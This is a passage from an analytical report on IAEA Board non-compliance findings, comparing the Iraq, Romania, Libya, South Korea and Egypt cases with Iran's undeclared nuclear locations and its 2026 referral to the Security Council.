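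Findlay saw the fall in votes for a finding, from 31 in 1991 to 17 in 2011, as evidence that the Board was becoming more political. But the case against Iraq in 1991 was also stronger than the case against Syria in 2011. Inspectors had uncovered Iraq's programme on the ground, whereas the Syrian finding concerned a destroyed building that had "very likely" been a reactor. Support has since recovered somewhat, with 19 votes for the finding on Iran in 2025 and 23 for the referral in 2026.

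### Iraq: a finding after the Security Council had acted

Iraq's case followed almost the reverse order. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and gave the IAEA much wider inspection powers than Iraq's safeguards agreement did. Questions raised by the first two inspections, in May and June, led Iraq to amend its declaration.

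On 18 July the Board made its first non-compliance finding. Iraq was a member of the Board and cast the only vote against. The Board then reported the case to the Security Council, which was already handling it.

The case also showed that the rules do not specify how a finding ends. The Security Council closed the IAEA's special mandate in Iraq in 2007 without declaring the country back in compliance. According to a leaked American cable that Findlay cites, Rockwood, then an IAEA lawyer, told US officials in 2009 that there was no set process for closing a case. In March 2010 Amano sent the Council a letter praising Iraq's cooperation, and the Council lifted the remaining weapons-related sanctions that December.

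### Romania and Libya: states that reported themselves

In April 1992 Romania's new government told the IAEA that Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime, overthrown in 1989, had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. That is 1/80,000 of a significant quantity. The government asked for a special inspection, which confirmed its account within weeks.

Blix reported the non-compliance to the Board orally on 16 June. He acknowledged that safeguards were not designed to detect such small amounts, but said this did not release states from "scrupulously observing" their agreements. The next day the Board's chair attributed the breach to "the former regime", thanked the new government and asked Blix to inform the Security Council "for information purposes".

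Libya had far more to admit. On 19 December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, its leader Muammar Gaddafi announced that it would give up its weapons of mass destruction programmes. Libyan officials told the IAEA that they had been developing uranium enrichment for more than a decade and had obtained documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Libya opened its sites to inspectors and agreed to send most of its undeclared enrichment equipment to the United States.

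In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance, commended it for its corrective steps and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The phrase could not bind the Council. But Libya, with Iraq in mind, wanted reassurance that nobody would use the referral to justify military action, and all five permanent members of the Council also sat on the Board. In April the Council's president issued a statement welcoming Libya's cooperation. In September 2008 the Board returned Libya to routine safeguards.

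Libya's breaches were at least as serious as those the IAEA had documented in Iran a few months earlier, yet Iran later faced sanctions while Libya emerged from isolation. This suggests that disclosure and cooperation can matter more to the outcome than the gravity of the breach. But Romania and Libya, which both reported their own breaches, also had other advantages. Romania's government was exposing its predecessor's conduct, and Libya had already reached an understanding with two permanent members of the Security Council.

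The IAEA found Romania and Libya in non-compliance even though both had reported their own breaches, but self-reporting led to milder consequences. South Korea disclosed its undeclared experiments five months after the Libyan finding and avoided a finding of non-compliance.

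## Undeclared experiments in South Korea and Egypt, settled without referral

South Korea and Egypt both did undeclared work on steps towards making weapon material, but the Board did not find either country in non-compliance. It dealt with South Korea in November 2004 and Egypt in early 2005, after the Secretariat had documented Iran's breaches but before the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Critics have compared the three cases ever since.

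### South Korea's experiments

The undeclared work took place mainly at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), the national nuclear laboratory. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), ElBaradei's report to the Board, describes four kinds:

| Work | Period | Starting material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of uranium oxide powder | Uranium at 0.72% uranium-235, barely above the natural level |
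| Plutonium separation | 1981–1982 | 2.5 kg of depleted uranium | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the irradiated fuel, of which South Korea thought less than 40 mg reached the final solution |
| Conversion to metal | 1980s | Natural uranium | About 154 kg of uranium metal |
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal | 200 mg of uranium, enriched to 10.2% on average and up to 77% |

In this type of laser enrichment, scientists heat uranium metal until it turns to vapour, then expose it to lasers tuned to a wavelength that uranium-235 atoms absorb and uranium-238 atoms do not. The uranium-235 atoms lose an electron and collect on a charged plate. The method can reach high enrichment in very few steps, but the 200 mg that KAERI's equipment produced contained only about 20 mg of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity.

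Inspectors confirmed the average enrichment by sampling the product, and a computer model of the equipment gave results consistent with the levels South Korea had reported. They also learned that, since 1993, KAERI had carried out at least ten uranium experiments related to the work of 2000, and that about 14 scientists had been involved. According to South Korea, only the institute's president had authorised the experiments.

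For the plutonium experiment, staff irradiated five small fuel pins for 82 days in a research reactor in Seoul and dissolved them in the spring of 1982. The plutonium was about 98% plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers prefer. South Korea still listed the pins as being in the reactor in its inventory of 31 May 1982. In September 1983 it reported them to the IAEA as discarded unirradiated fuel. The agency therefore had two false reports about the pins and no report of the plutonium separation.

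### How the work came to light

South Korea disclosed the laser experiments on 23 August 2004, but the Secretariat had been asking about the country's laser research since 2002 and about plutonium since 1999.

The plutonium inquiry began with swipe samples from hot cells in Seoul. In November 1997 the Secretariat learned that the samples contained two particles of slightly irradiated depleted uranium with plutonium. The Secretariat treated the result cautiously because routine sampling of hot cells was new. When it raised the result with South Korea in December 1999, the government did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. A second set of samples confirmed the result in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the plutonium experiment in March 2004, more than six years after the first result.

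In December 2002 and April 2003, South Korea refused IAEA requests to visit KAERI's laser centre. The IAEA had no clear right to enter and had asked for the visits as a transparency measure. It gained a clear right in February 2004, when South Korea's Additional Protocol came into force. Inspectors visited the centre in March, but South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration under the protocol. South Korea also continued to say that the laser research had used no nuclear material, but its declaration in August showed that it had.

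The South Korean government said it had discovered the enrichment only in June 2004. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, KAERI did not tell the science ministry until late that month and seems to have thought it could hide such a small amount of enriched uranium. A diplomat quoted in Dawn said KAERI's president had also known about the plutonium work. If the government did not know, that would explain its false statements about the lasers, but the safeguards agreement binds the state regardless of which officials knew.

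Even South Korea's August declaration was incomplete. Some of the conversion work emerged only through inspections, and the country described the chemical enrichment in October, after the Secretariat asked about published information.

### The Board's "serious concern"

ElBaradei told the Board in September 2004 that the unreported work was "a matter of serious concern". In his written report that November, he repeated the phrase and listed South Korea's failures to report, but did not call them non-compliance.

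On 26 November the Board agreed a conclusion that its chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, had drafted in place of a resolution. The text, which the IAEA (2004) published, repeats the "serious concern" and then gives the points in South Korea's favour:

- The quantities of nuclear material had not been significant.
- There was no indication that the experiments had continued.
- South Korea had taken corrective action and cooperated actively.
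- It had an Additional Protocol in force, and the case showed how useful the protocol was.

The Board did not say why failures of "serious concern" fell short of non-compliance, and it settled the case before the Secretariat had finished its work. Inspectors could not confirm how much uranium metal South Korea had made, because KAERI had dismantled the laboratories in 1994. South Korea said no operating records of the plutonium experiment remained. Samples of uranium that supposedly came from a Korean coal mine turned out to be depleted, whereas uranium from a mine would be natural. ElBaradei made no further special report on South Korea.

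Findlay describes an American government divided over whether to report South Korea to the Security Council. State Department officials who handled Korea did not want an ally treated like Iran. John Bolton, then the department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that a report to the Council could show South Korea was not seeking weapons. Others suspected him of wanting a precedent for referring Iran. South Korea lobbied hard in Washington, and at the November meeting the American ambassador argued that the breach was not worth reporting to the Council.

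### Egypt's unreported material

The Egyptian case began when IAEA staff noticed that current and former officials of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority had published papers about nuclear work that Egypt had not declared. The Secretariat raised the matter in September 2004, and inspectors visited the research centre at Inshas, near Cairo, the following month.

ElBaradei reported to the Board on 14 February 2005. According to the Arms Control Association and to Goldschmidt's account in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Egypt had failed to declare:

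- 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal and about 9.5 kg of thorium compounds, all missing from its first inventory in 1982
- imported fuel rods with uranium enriched to 10%, some of which scientists had dissolved in experiments before the safeguards agreement took effect
- 16 experiments between 1990 and 2003 in which scientists irradiated small amounts of natural uranium, as well as similar work with thorium
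- a pilot plant for separating plutonium and uranium, which Egypt tested with undeclared uranium in 1987 but never completed
- a plant for making medical and industrial isotopes, which it should have announced in 1997

The scientists dissolved the irradiated uranium and thorium, a step towards separating plutonium or uranium-233, but did not extract either. If the uranium in the tetrafluoride was natural, it amounted to about half a percent of a significant quantity.

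Egypt attributed the failures to "differing interpretations" of its obligations, particularly for small amounts of nuclear material used in research. ElBaradei blamed neglect and poor oversight. He later wrote that the Egyptians, out of embarrassment, had tried to delay the first inspection so they could clean the place up. In a 2015 interview with Findlay, however, Heinonen accused the Egyptians of "cheating, lying, threatening".

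ElBaradei called Egypt's failures "a matter of concern", dropping the word "serious" that he had used for South Korea's. He told reporters on 28 February that they were regrettable but that the IAEA had seen no proliferation concern. The Board again agreed on a summary by its chair instead of adopting a resolution. Unlike with South Korea's report, it did not ask for Egypt's to be made public.

Findlay heard that ElBaradei was keen to pursue the case, although some people expected him to be lenient because he is Egyptian and was standing for re-election.

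### The enriched particles at Inshas

In February 2005 the Secretariat was still analysing samples and checking Egypt's explanations. Yet the case then stopped appearing in the IAEA's annual reports, and the Safeguards Implementation Report did not cover it again until the edition for 2008. *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (Goldschmidt, 2009) quotes the leaked page on Egypt from that edition.

It disclosed that Egypt had handed over more unreported material between 2004 and 2006, and that a nationwide search begun after October 2006 had turned up still more, including depleted uranium. It also disclosed that Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority had told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the legal power to control all nuclear material in the country. ElBaradei had not mentioned this in his 2005 report.

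In 2007 and 2008, environmental samples from Inshas contained particles of low enriched and highly enriched uranium. Egypt thought the particles might have arrived on contaminated containers for radioactive isotopes. The IAEA had not yet identified a source.

The Secretariat nevertheless declared the issues from 2005 "no longer outstanding" and said it would pursue the particles through routine verification. Goldschmidt saw no grounds for suspecting a deliberate effort to evade safeguards, but he objected to the Secretariat's slow and incomplete reporting because the Board could not judge new evidence it had not received. Heinonen wrote in November 2010 that the particle question was still unresolved.

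A dispute over the particles also showed how much Egypt wanted to avoid another report to the Board. After a senior IAEA official mentioned them in a speech, Egypt's ambassador wrote a letter accusing the agency of disclosing confidential information and getting its facts wrong. ElBaradei replied that he would give the Board a detailed account of what inspectors had found unless Egypt withdrew the letter. He received a conciliatory answer within days.

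### How the cases compare with Iran's

| | Iran, November 2003 | South Korea, November 2004 | Egypt, February 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Laboratory experiments with hundreds of kilograms of uranium compounds; two enrichment plants under construction | Milligrams of enriched uranium and separated plutonium; about 154 kg of uranium metal | 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride; small irradiation experiments; no enrichment |
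| Duration | About 18 years | On and off from 1979 to 2000 | On and off from before 1982 to 2003 |
| Concealment | Repeated false accounts; an altered workshop; a policy of concealment, according to the IAEA | False inventory reports, denials and refused visits | Missing declarations, although scientists had published some of the work |
| Cooperation | Promised in full in October 2003, under pressure | Active from August 2004; Additional Protocol in force | Active after September 2004; no Additional Protocol |
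| Political weight | Suspected by the United States of seeking a weapon | American ally and party to the talks on North Korea's programme | Home country of the Director General |

Iran's enrichment tests were small too, using less than 2 kg of uranium gas. Goldschmidt cites them to argue that a breach can be serious even when it involves little material. The tests mattered because Iran was building plants that could use the results on an industrial scale. Neither South Korea nor Egypt had an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

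South Korea's critics point to the level of enrichment rather than the quantity. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), by the journalist Gareth Porter, quotes the American analyst David Albright as saying that South Korea had made "something close to bomb-grade". Albright inferred that somebody wanted the ability to make weapons. That is a possible explanation for the 77% peak, but KAERI was also using lasers to separate isotopes of other metals, and the IAEA found no sign that the uranium work had continued.

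Iran and South Korea differed more clearly in scale than in concealment. Goldschmidt found no policy of concealment in South Korea or Egypt, but acknowledged that some of South Korea's early actions could look like attempts to hide past failures. Iran's deception was broader and involved the national programme, while South Korea attributed its breaches to scientists acting without permission. A diplomat quoted by SpaceWar considered Egypt's work even less serious than South Korea's.

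### What the Board said and what critics infer

The Board publicly justified its treatment of South Korea by citing the small quantities of material, the end of the experiments, and South Korea's corrections and cooperation. It did not mention South Korea's alliance with the United States or the negotiations with North Korea. Goldschmidt, who headed the Department of Safeguards at the time, inferred that politics played a dominant part. He thought a referral would have been embarrassing while South Korea was helping to negotiate over North Korea's departure from the NPT, and while the Board had made no finding against Iran for much worse breaches.

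The Board's reasons for settling Egypt's case without referral are mostly inferred. Goldschmidt thought the Board had probably relied on the South Korean precedent and wanted to avoid putting Egypt in the same category as Iran. It may also have given weight to the small amounts of material, the age of some of the work and the fact that scientists had published it. He found none of these reasons satisfactory. Much of the work was sensitive regardless of the amounts, and some experiments had continued until 2003. If publication excused a failure to declare, a state could protect secret work by publishing an article about part of it.

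### Whether this was a double standard

The best defence of the Board is Carlson's argument that only a material breach should go to the Security Council. Carlson attributes the failures in both countries to problems such as poor training, weak regulators and a poor safeguards culture, which the Council could have done little about. By the time the Board met, both states were correcting their accounts and admitting inspectors, and neither was close to having enough material for a weapon.

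But this defence does not fit the Board's earlier decisions. The Board had treated Romania's 100 mg of plutonium as non-compliance, even though Romania reported it voluntarily. In the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, Findlay groups Romania with South Korea and Egypt as cases that a single report settled. The Board had also found Libya non-compliant despite its cooperation. It could have informed the Security Council about South Korea "for information purposes", as it had about Libya eight months earlier.

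ElBaradei believed that the South Korean case had proved the Secretariat right. The United States had argued for automatic referral when Iran was accused, but now wanted discretion for an ally. In his memoirs, which Findlay quotes, ElBaradei describes the question as how to report "various degrees of non-compliance". That wording suggests that he, too, saw some degree of non-compliance in South Korea's conduct.

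The Board's choice of words is therefore easier to criticise as a double standard than the difference in consequences. Iran's programme was larger, its deception more extensive and its explanations less complete, so the Board had good reasons to treat it more severely. It had much less reason to call Romania's breach non-compliance and avoid the word for South Korea's. Egypt's case is harder to judge. Goldschmidt conceded that none of its failures alone would have justified a special report, but thought that their number and duration did.

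At first, the Board made no non-compliance finding against Iran either, which also weakens the claim that it singled Iran out from the start. But by the time the Board made that finding in September 2005, Iran had corrected many of its old breaches, as South Korea had. Iran could therefore reasonably argue that its conduct in the negotiations had affected the Board's decision to call those breaches non-compliance.

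As a remedy, Goldschmidt proposed in 2009 that the Board adopt resolutions finding South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance, commend their cooperation and send the papers to the Security Council for information only. The Board never did so.

### Later safeguards conclusions

The public Safeguards Statement for 2004 grouped South Korea, without naming it, with Iran and Libya as states that had failed to report nuclear activities. For 2007, the Secretariat drew the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in South Korea remained in peaceful activities, and it did so every year through 2018, according to Heinonen's paper for UNIDIR. These conclusions support the Board's judgement that the experiments were not part of a continuing secret programme, but they do not settle whether the original breaches were non-compliance.

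Because Egypt had no Additional Protocol, the Secretariat could conclude only that Egypt's declared material remained in peaceful activities. It reached that conclusion for 2008, although it still could not explain the enriched uranium particles. Goldschmidt called the statement "correct but misleading". The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2013 that Egypt was still not meeting its reporting requirements.

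The Secretariat drew the same conclusion about declared material in Egypt for 2018. It did so that year for Syria too, where inspectors later found about 73 tonnes of undeclared uranium metal.

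## Iran's undeclared locations, from uranium particles to the Security Council

Iran's second safeguards case went through every stage from a first report to a referral. In September 2018, public reports alleged that Iran had stored nuclear material and equipment at Turquzabad, a warehouse district in Tehran. Eight years later, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council. By then, the Secretariat had investigated four undeclared locations, which it linked to a secret nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s.

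### The first samples

According to the IAEA's assessment of May 2025, the Secretariat could not at first confirm the reports about Turquzabad, so it monitored the site by satellite without contacting Iran. From early November 2018, the images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground. In January 2019, the Secretariat asked Iran whether it had used or stored nuclear material there, and Iran said it had not.

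Iran was then applying its Additional Protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal, so inspectors could use complementary access. They took swipe samples on 22 February 2019, about five months after the allegation became public. Most of the shipping containers that interested the agency were gone, but the dust held many particles of processed natural uranium, whose composition suggested chemical conversion. Other particles were slightly depleted or low enriched. Some of the enriched ones contained uranium-236, a sign that the uranium had been in a reactor, and some had as much as 18% uranium-235.

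### Three more locations

During 2019 the Secretariat also asked Iran about three other places. It had ground photographs of two, Varamin and "Marivan" (its name for a site near the town of Abadeh). It located both by matching the photographs to satellite images, helped at Marivan by the shape of the mountains.

| Location | What the IAEA suspected | Clean-up | Access for inspectors | Particles |
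|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Storage of nuclear material or contaminated equipment | July 2018 to February 2019 | February 2019 | Natural, slightly depleted and low enriched uranium |
| Varamin | Uranium conversion | January to May 2004 | Refused in January 2020, granted later that year | Natural uranium |
| Marivan | Explosive tests and planned use of nuclear material | July 2019 to January 2021 | Refused in January 2020, granted later that year | Depleted uranium |
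| Lavisan-Shian | Drilling of a uranium metal disc | December 2003 to March 2004 | A visit in 2004; no later request | No samples in this investigation |

The demolition at Marivan began directly after the Secretariat told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. On 17 July 2019, the IAEA asked Iran to stop. In its reply to the 2025 assessment, which the IAEA published as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran blamed the demolition on people scavenging for scrap metal.

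In June 2020 the Board called on Iran to cooperate. Grossi then went to Tehran, and on 26 August the two sides issued a joint statement. In it, Iran agreed to open Varamin and Marivan "voluntarily", though the IAEA maintains that Iran had no right to refuse under its protocol. The agency said in the statement that, based on the information it then had, it had no further questions and no further requests for access to undeclared places.

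Inspectors visited both locations within weeks. They could not get into the control bunker at Marivan's explosives range, and satellite images later showed that Iran had demolished it.

### Testing Iran's explanations

The Secretariat called most of Iran's answers "not technically credible". The reasons differ in strength.

Iran described Turquzabad as a scrapyard and suggested that the particles came from a piece of equipment sold by a declared uranium plant at Bandar Abbas. This explanation could be tested because uranium from Bandar Abbas typically contains certain impurities. The particles from Turquzabad lacked them.

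Iran said that a company had extracted sodium sulphate at Varamin until 2004, but neither the samples nor the satellite images supported this. Iran correctly replied that a failure to find sodium sulphate does not prove that nobody produced it there, but this does not explain the uranium.

Iran said the bunker at Marivan had sheltered soldiers who were destroying old ammunition. The Secretariat answered that the soldiers did not need a bunker, because on a large open range they could stand far enough away. This rebuttal is weaker, since an army can build a bunker it does not need. To explain the depleted uranium, Iran pointed to a mine that another country had operated in the 1960s and 1970s, and the Secretariat accepted this as a possible explanation.

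By March 2022 Iran was attributing the uranium at Turquzabad to sabotage, claiming that somebody had planted it. In 2019 inspectors had noticed an unusual number of security cameras at a warehouse there, so the Secretariat asked whether the cameras had recorded anything. Iran replied that it had installed them only after the publicity of September 2018. The IAEA says that photographs, some of them published in Iranian media, showed the cameras in place earlier. Iran denies that Iranian media published any such photographs and says the agency never showed it one.

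In May 2025 Iranian officials presented documents about an alleged network of saboteurs, including two printed emails. The Secretariat considered the claim unsubstantiated. It had also found that some particles at Turquzabad matched uranium from Iran's own Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, so saboteurs would have needed uranium from the same source. The Secretariat acknowledged that Iran had learned of this match only recently and might need more time to respond.

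### What "no longer outstanding" meant this time

On 5 March 2022 Grossi and Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, agreed on a schedule of written answers, follow-up questions and meetings so that Grossi could report his conclusions by June. Iran's answers did not settle the matter, and on 8 June the Board expressed "profound concern" that the questions about three locations remained open.

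The fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, was no longer on the list. Grossi had told the Board in March that the issue was "no longer outstanding at this stage". The Secretariat had used similar words in 2008 when Iran's explanations fitted the evidence, but this time it used them because it had run out of ways to investigate. The IAEA said it was not continuing because Iran was providing no information, the site had been levelled long ago, and nearly two decades had passed. The Secretariat's view that Iran had used undeclared uranium there did not change.

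A state could therefore remove a question from the active list by destroying the evidence and staying silent. In 2025 the Secretariat clarified that "no longer outstanding" did not mean "resolved".

The joint statement of 4 March 2023 was looser than the 2022 plan and set no deadlines. In it, Iran said it was ready to provide further information about, and access to, the three remaining locations, and to allow extra monitoring voluntarily. Some progress followed. Iran allowed additional cameras at a plant making centrifuge parts, and in May the Secretariat stopped treating the particles at Marivan as an outstanding issue. But that September Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, which its safeguards agreement allows. Grossi proposed ways to revive the statement in May 2024, but the technical talks planned for later that month never took place.

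### The uranium balance at Jabr Ibn Hayan

The laboratory's scientists had secretly made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000. Iran declared the experiments in 2003, but inspectors could not measure the uranium in the waste accurately, so the material balance relied on Iran's figures. In 2014 the IAEA concluded that measurement error could explain an apparent shortfall.

A better test became possible in March 2022, when Iran dissolved the metal and waste, which it declared as 302.7 kg of natural uranium, at its conversion plant in Isfahan. Nearly all the laboratory's metal came from one batch of imported uranium with a characteristic trace of uranium-236. If somebody mixes it with ordinary natural uranium, which has almost none, the concentration falls. Analysts can then work out how much of the mixture came from the laboratory:

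uranium from the laboratory = total uranium in the tank × (uranium-236 concentration in the tank ÷ concentration in the laboratory's uranium)

Suppose a tank contains 100 kg of uranium, with a uranium-236 concentration 90% of that in the laboratory's uranium. Then 90 kg came from the laboratory and 10 kg from elsewhere. If the state had declared a delivery of 100 kg from the laboratory, 10 kg would be missing.

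The IAEA found such a dilution. Iran said the tanks had already contained an unknown amount of uranium. That could explain the extra uranium but not the shortfall in the laboratory's own material. The agency judged the shortfall to be far beyond measurement error, but its published assessment gives no figure.

Both sides cite the seals that the agency had kept on the material since 2003. Iran argues that nothing could have gone missing under seal. The Secretariat concludes that the 2003 declaration must therefore have been wrong. The Secretariat has the better argument, because an intact seal shows that nobody has opened the container but doesn't confirm the original figure for its contents.

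In February 2024 Iran submitted corrected accounts for the Isfahan plant, and the IAEA accepted them. The correction implied that the laboratory had sent less uranium than Iran had declared. When the Secretariat followed this up, Iran disputed the calculation and withdrew the corrected accounts that October.

### The assessment of May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of "past and present outstanding issues". He delivered it on 31 May 2025 as GOV/2025/25. In that report, the Secretariat now linked the four locations to one another and to the missing uranium.

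The Secretariat assessed that an institute at Lavisan-Shian had about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal from the Jabr Ibn Hayan experiments. That is only a thousandth of a significant quantity, but in 2003 staff drilled and processed some of the metal to make neutron sources, small devices that release neutrons to start the chain reaction in a bomb. They tested these in scaled-down explosive assemblies at least twice, on 15 February and 3 July. The Secretariat had photographs and a detailed analysis of the material, which it compared with analyses that Iran had supplied in 2003. It never found the disc in the photographs and could not rule out that Iran had melted it into its declared stock.

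**Marivan.** Iran carried out explosive tests in 2003, four of them with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, which compress the core of a bomb. It also tested shielding for neutron detectors in housing identical to one developed at Lavisan-Shian. The Secretariat assessed that Iran planned later tests with small amounts of nuclear material, but had no information on whether they took place.

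**Varamin** was a pilot plant that turned uranium ore into oxide between 1999 and 2003 and processed some of the oxide further on a laboratory scale. The ore came from the Gchine mine, and the IAEA had closed its questions about that mine in 2008. When Iran dismantled the plant, staff packed equipment and material into 13 containers and classed five of them as essential. Iran had also planned a larger plant, but the IAEA did not know whether it had been built.

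**Turquzabad** held the containers from Varamin until 2018, along with material or contaminated equipment from the Jabr Ibn Hayan experiments. The Secretariat concluded from the heavy, widespread contamination that nuclear material had been present. It believed Iran might have removed some containers intact in 2018, but Iran says workers cut all of them up for scrap. The agency had no assessment of where the enriched particles came from.

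The evidence is strongest for undeclared uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad, where laboratory results support the documents and images. The details of the 2003 weapons work depend much more on information supplied by others. Iran says that this information came from Israel, its enemy, and that the photographs are not authentic. The photographs of Marivan match the real landscape, which shows that they depict the place, but not what every object in them was for.

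The Secretariat concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi named Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, then referred to "these three locations". According to the more precise written assessment, Iran kept the programme's remains at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018.

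The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It could not tell whether Iran had used up that material, mixed it with declared material or still had it outside safeguards. It had no credible indications that Iran was still running an undeclared, structured nuclear programme.

Specialists who accepted these findings disagreed about how to respond. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) called for an immediate referral and criticised the Secretariat for leaving out most of the programme's other sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy* agreed that Iran had broken its obligations, but advised against a resolution while Iran and the United States were negotiating.

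### The finding of 12 June 2025

The Board adopted its resolution by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The IAEA's text contains three separate findings:

- Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time over undeclared material and activities constitute non-compliance, under Article XII.C of the Statute.
- The agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, the test in Iran's safeguards agreement.
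- Its inability to give assurance that the programme is peaceful raises questions for the Security Council, under Article III.B.4 of the Statute.

The Board noted the Secretariat's conclusions about undeclared uranium and the old programme, but did not base its non-compliance finding on them. This made the finding easier to defend, because governments could doubt the account of a test in February 2003 and still accept that Iran had refused access in 2020 and left questions about uranium particles unanswered.

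The Board put off deciding when to report to the Security Council and what the report would include. It asked Iran to explain the uranium particles at two locations, to say where the missing material or equipment was, and to provide the documents and access needed to check its answers.

The Express Tribune noted that Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. An air campaign takes much longer than a day to prepare, so the vote is more likely to have affected the attack's timing or public justification than to have caused it, if it had any effect. Showing even that would require evidence of how Israel's leaders made the decision. The Arms Control Association had warned that a censure could increase the risk of conflict, but it expected Iran to retaliate by expanding its programme or reducing cooperation. The bombing began before such an escalation could fully develop.

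### Fifteen months between finding and referral

The Board had been passing resolutions on the undeclared locations since 2020. None before June 2025 contained a formal finding of non-compliance, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) points out.

| Resolution | What the Board did | For, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Called on Iran to cooperate | – |
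| June 2022 | Expressed "profound concern" about three locations | – |
| November 2022 | Declared action by Iran "essential and urgent" | – |
| June 2024 | Repeated this and asked Iran to readmit the inspectors it had rejected | – |
| November 2024 | Requested the comprehensive assessment | – |
| June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19, 3, 11 |
| November 2025 | Requested regular reports on Iran, with copies to the Security Council | 19, 3, 12 |
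| June 2026 | Recalled the finding and regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance | 21, 3, 10 |
| September 2026 | Referred Iran to the Security Council | 23, 3, 8 |

After the finding, the case became tied to two other disputes. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered "snapback", a procedure under the 2015 deal for restoring the Security Council's earlier resolutions on Iran. The Board's November resolution (vote reported in JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*) covered Iran's compliance with both the restored resolutions and its safeguards agreement. It required the IAEA to send its reports to the Security Council and the Board at the same time (IAEA, 2025). The Council was therefore receiving regular reports on Iran before the referral.

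The other dispute concerned the bombed plants, where inspectors could no longer verify Iran's enriched uranium. By June 2026 this had become the Board's main concern. In its resolution of 10 June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board demanded complete information on Iran's nuclear material and access to verify it, and repeated that it was ready to decide on a report to the Council. It also dated the non-compliance finding to 12 June 2025, not June 2026 as stated in the Arms Control Association's later article on the referral.

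The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the four governments that proposed the referral, says the Board could have reported Iran in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026, but each time gave it an opportunity to change course instead. In the latest reporting period, Iran had given inspectors no access to any nuclear facility.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council. China, Niger and Russia voted against, and ABC News reported that one member could not vote because it was behind with its payments. Grossi had to send the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report to New York, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) stressed that the underlying finding predated the war between Iran and the United States and concerned the uranium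 traces, not the newer dispute over the bombed sites.

### The objections and the replies

Iran's main objection to the investigation is that the Board closed the file in 2015. In its reply to the assessment, Iran says the Secretariat contradicted its own 2015 final assessment, reopened matters at Lavisan-Shian that it had settled in 2004, and covered four locations although only two were still at issue.

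The Arms Control Association answers that the IAEA was trying to account for nuclear material, which Iran's safeguards agreement requires whatever happened to the weapons inquiry. Iran could have explained where the uranium went without confessing to a weapons programme. Iran had also accepted a similar distinction in its August 2020 joint statement with the IAEA, in which both referred to the 2015 resolution and agreed that the new questions related exclusively to material and activities subject to safeguards. As for the number of locations, the Board had asked about past as well as present issues. Iran's objection is stronger against the passages on implosion tests, which go well beyond accounting for uranium.

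On the day of the referral, China, Iran and Russia jointly declared that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter, the Arms Control Association reported. The sponsors replied that the Statute obliges the Board to report any non-compliance it finds. By their own account, however, the Board had put off reporting for fifteen months for diplomatic reasons, which slightly weakens their claim that the duty was mandatory. Politics clearly influenced the timing, but the referral still had a legal basis because the finding was already on record and Iran had not remedied the breach.

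Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, also argued that safe access to the bombed plants was "materially impossible". That argument does not explain Iran's silence about Varamin and Turquzabad, which began years before the bombing. Two weeks after Najafi's statement, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran was also withholding access as a bargaining chip.

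### What the Security Council has done

The Council met on the referral in October. Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026) reported that China and Russia objected to the meeting. On 7 December the Council heard a briefing on a report by the UN Secretary-General, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Coverage of the two meetings describes debate but no new measures. The UN committee for enforcing the older sanctions was also deadlocked, as *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reported the day after the referral.

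Iran disputes the Council's right to discuss the case. After the December meeting, its deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, said that Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal, expired on 18 October 2025 and that all reporting under it should have ended then. Press TV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026) adds that Darzi thanked China and Russia for opposing the meeting, and Pakistan and Somalia for declining to support it. The Board made its referral under the IAEA's Statute, which has no expiry date, so the referral does not depend on whether Iran is right about the resolution.

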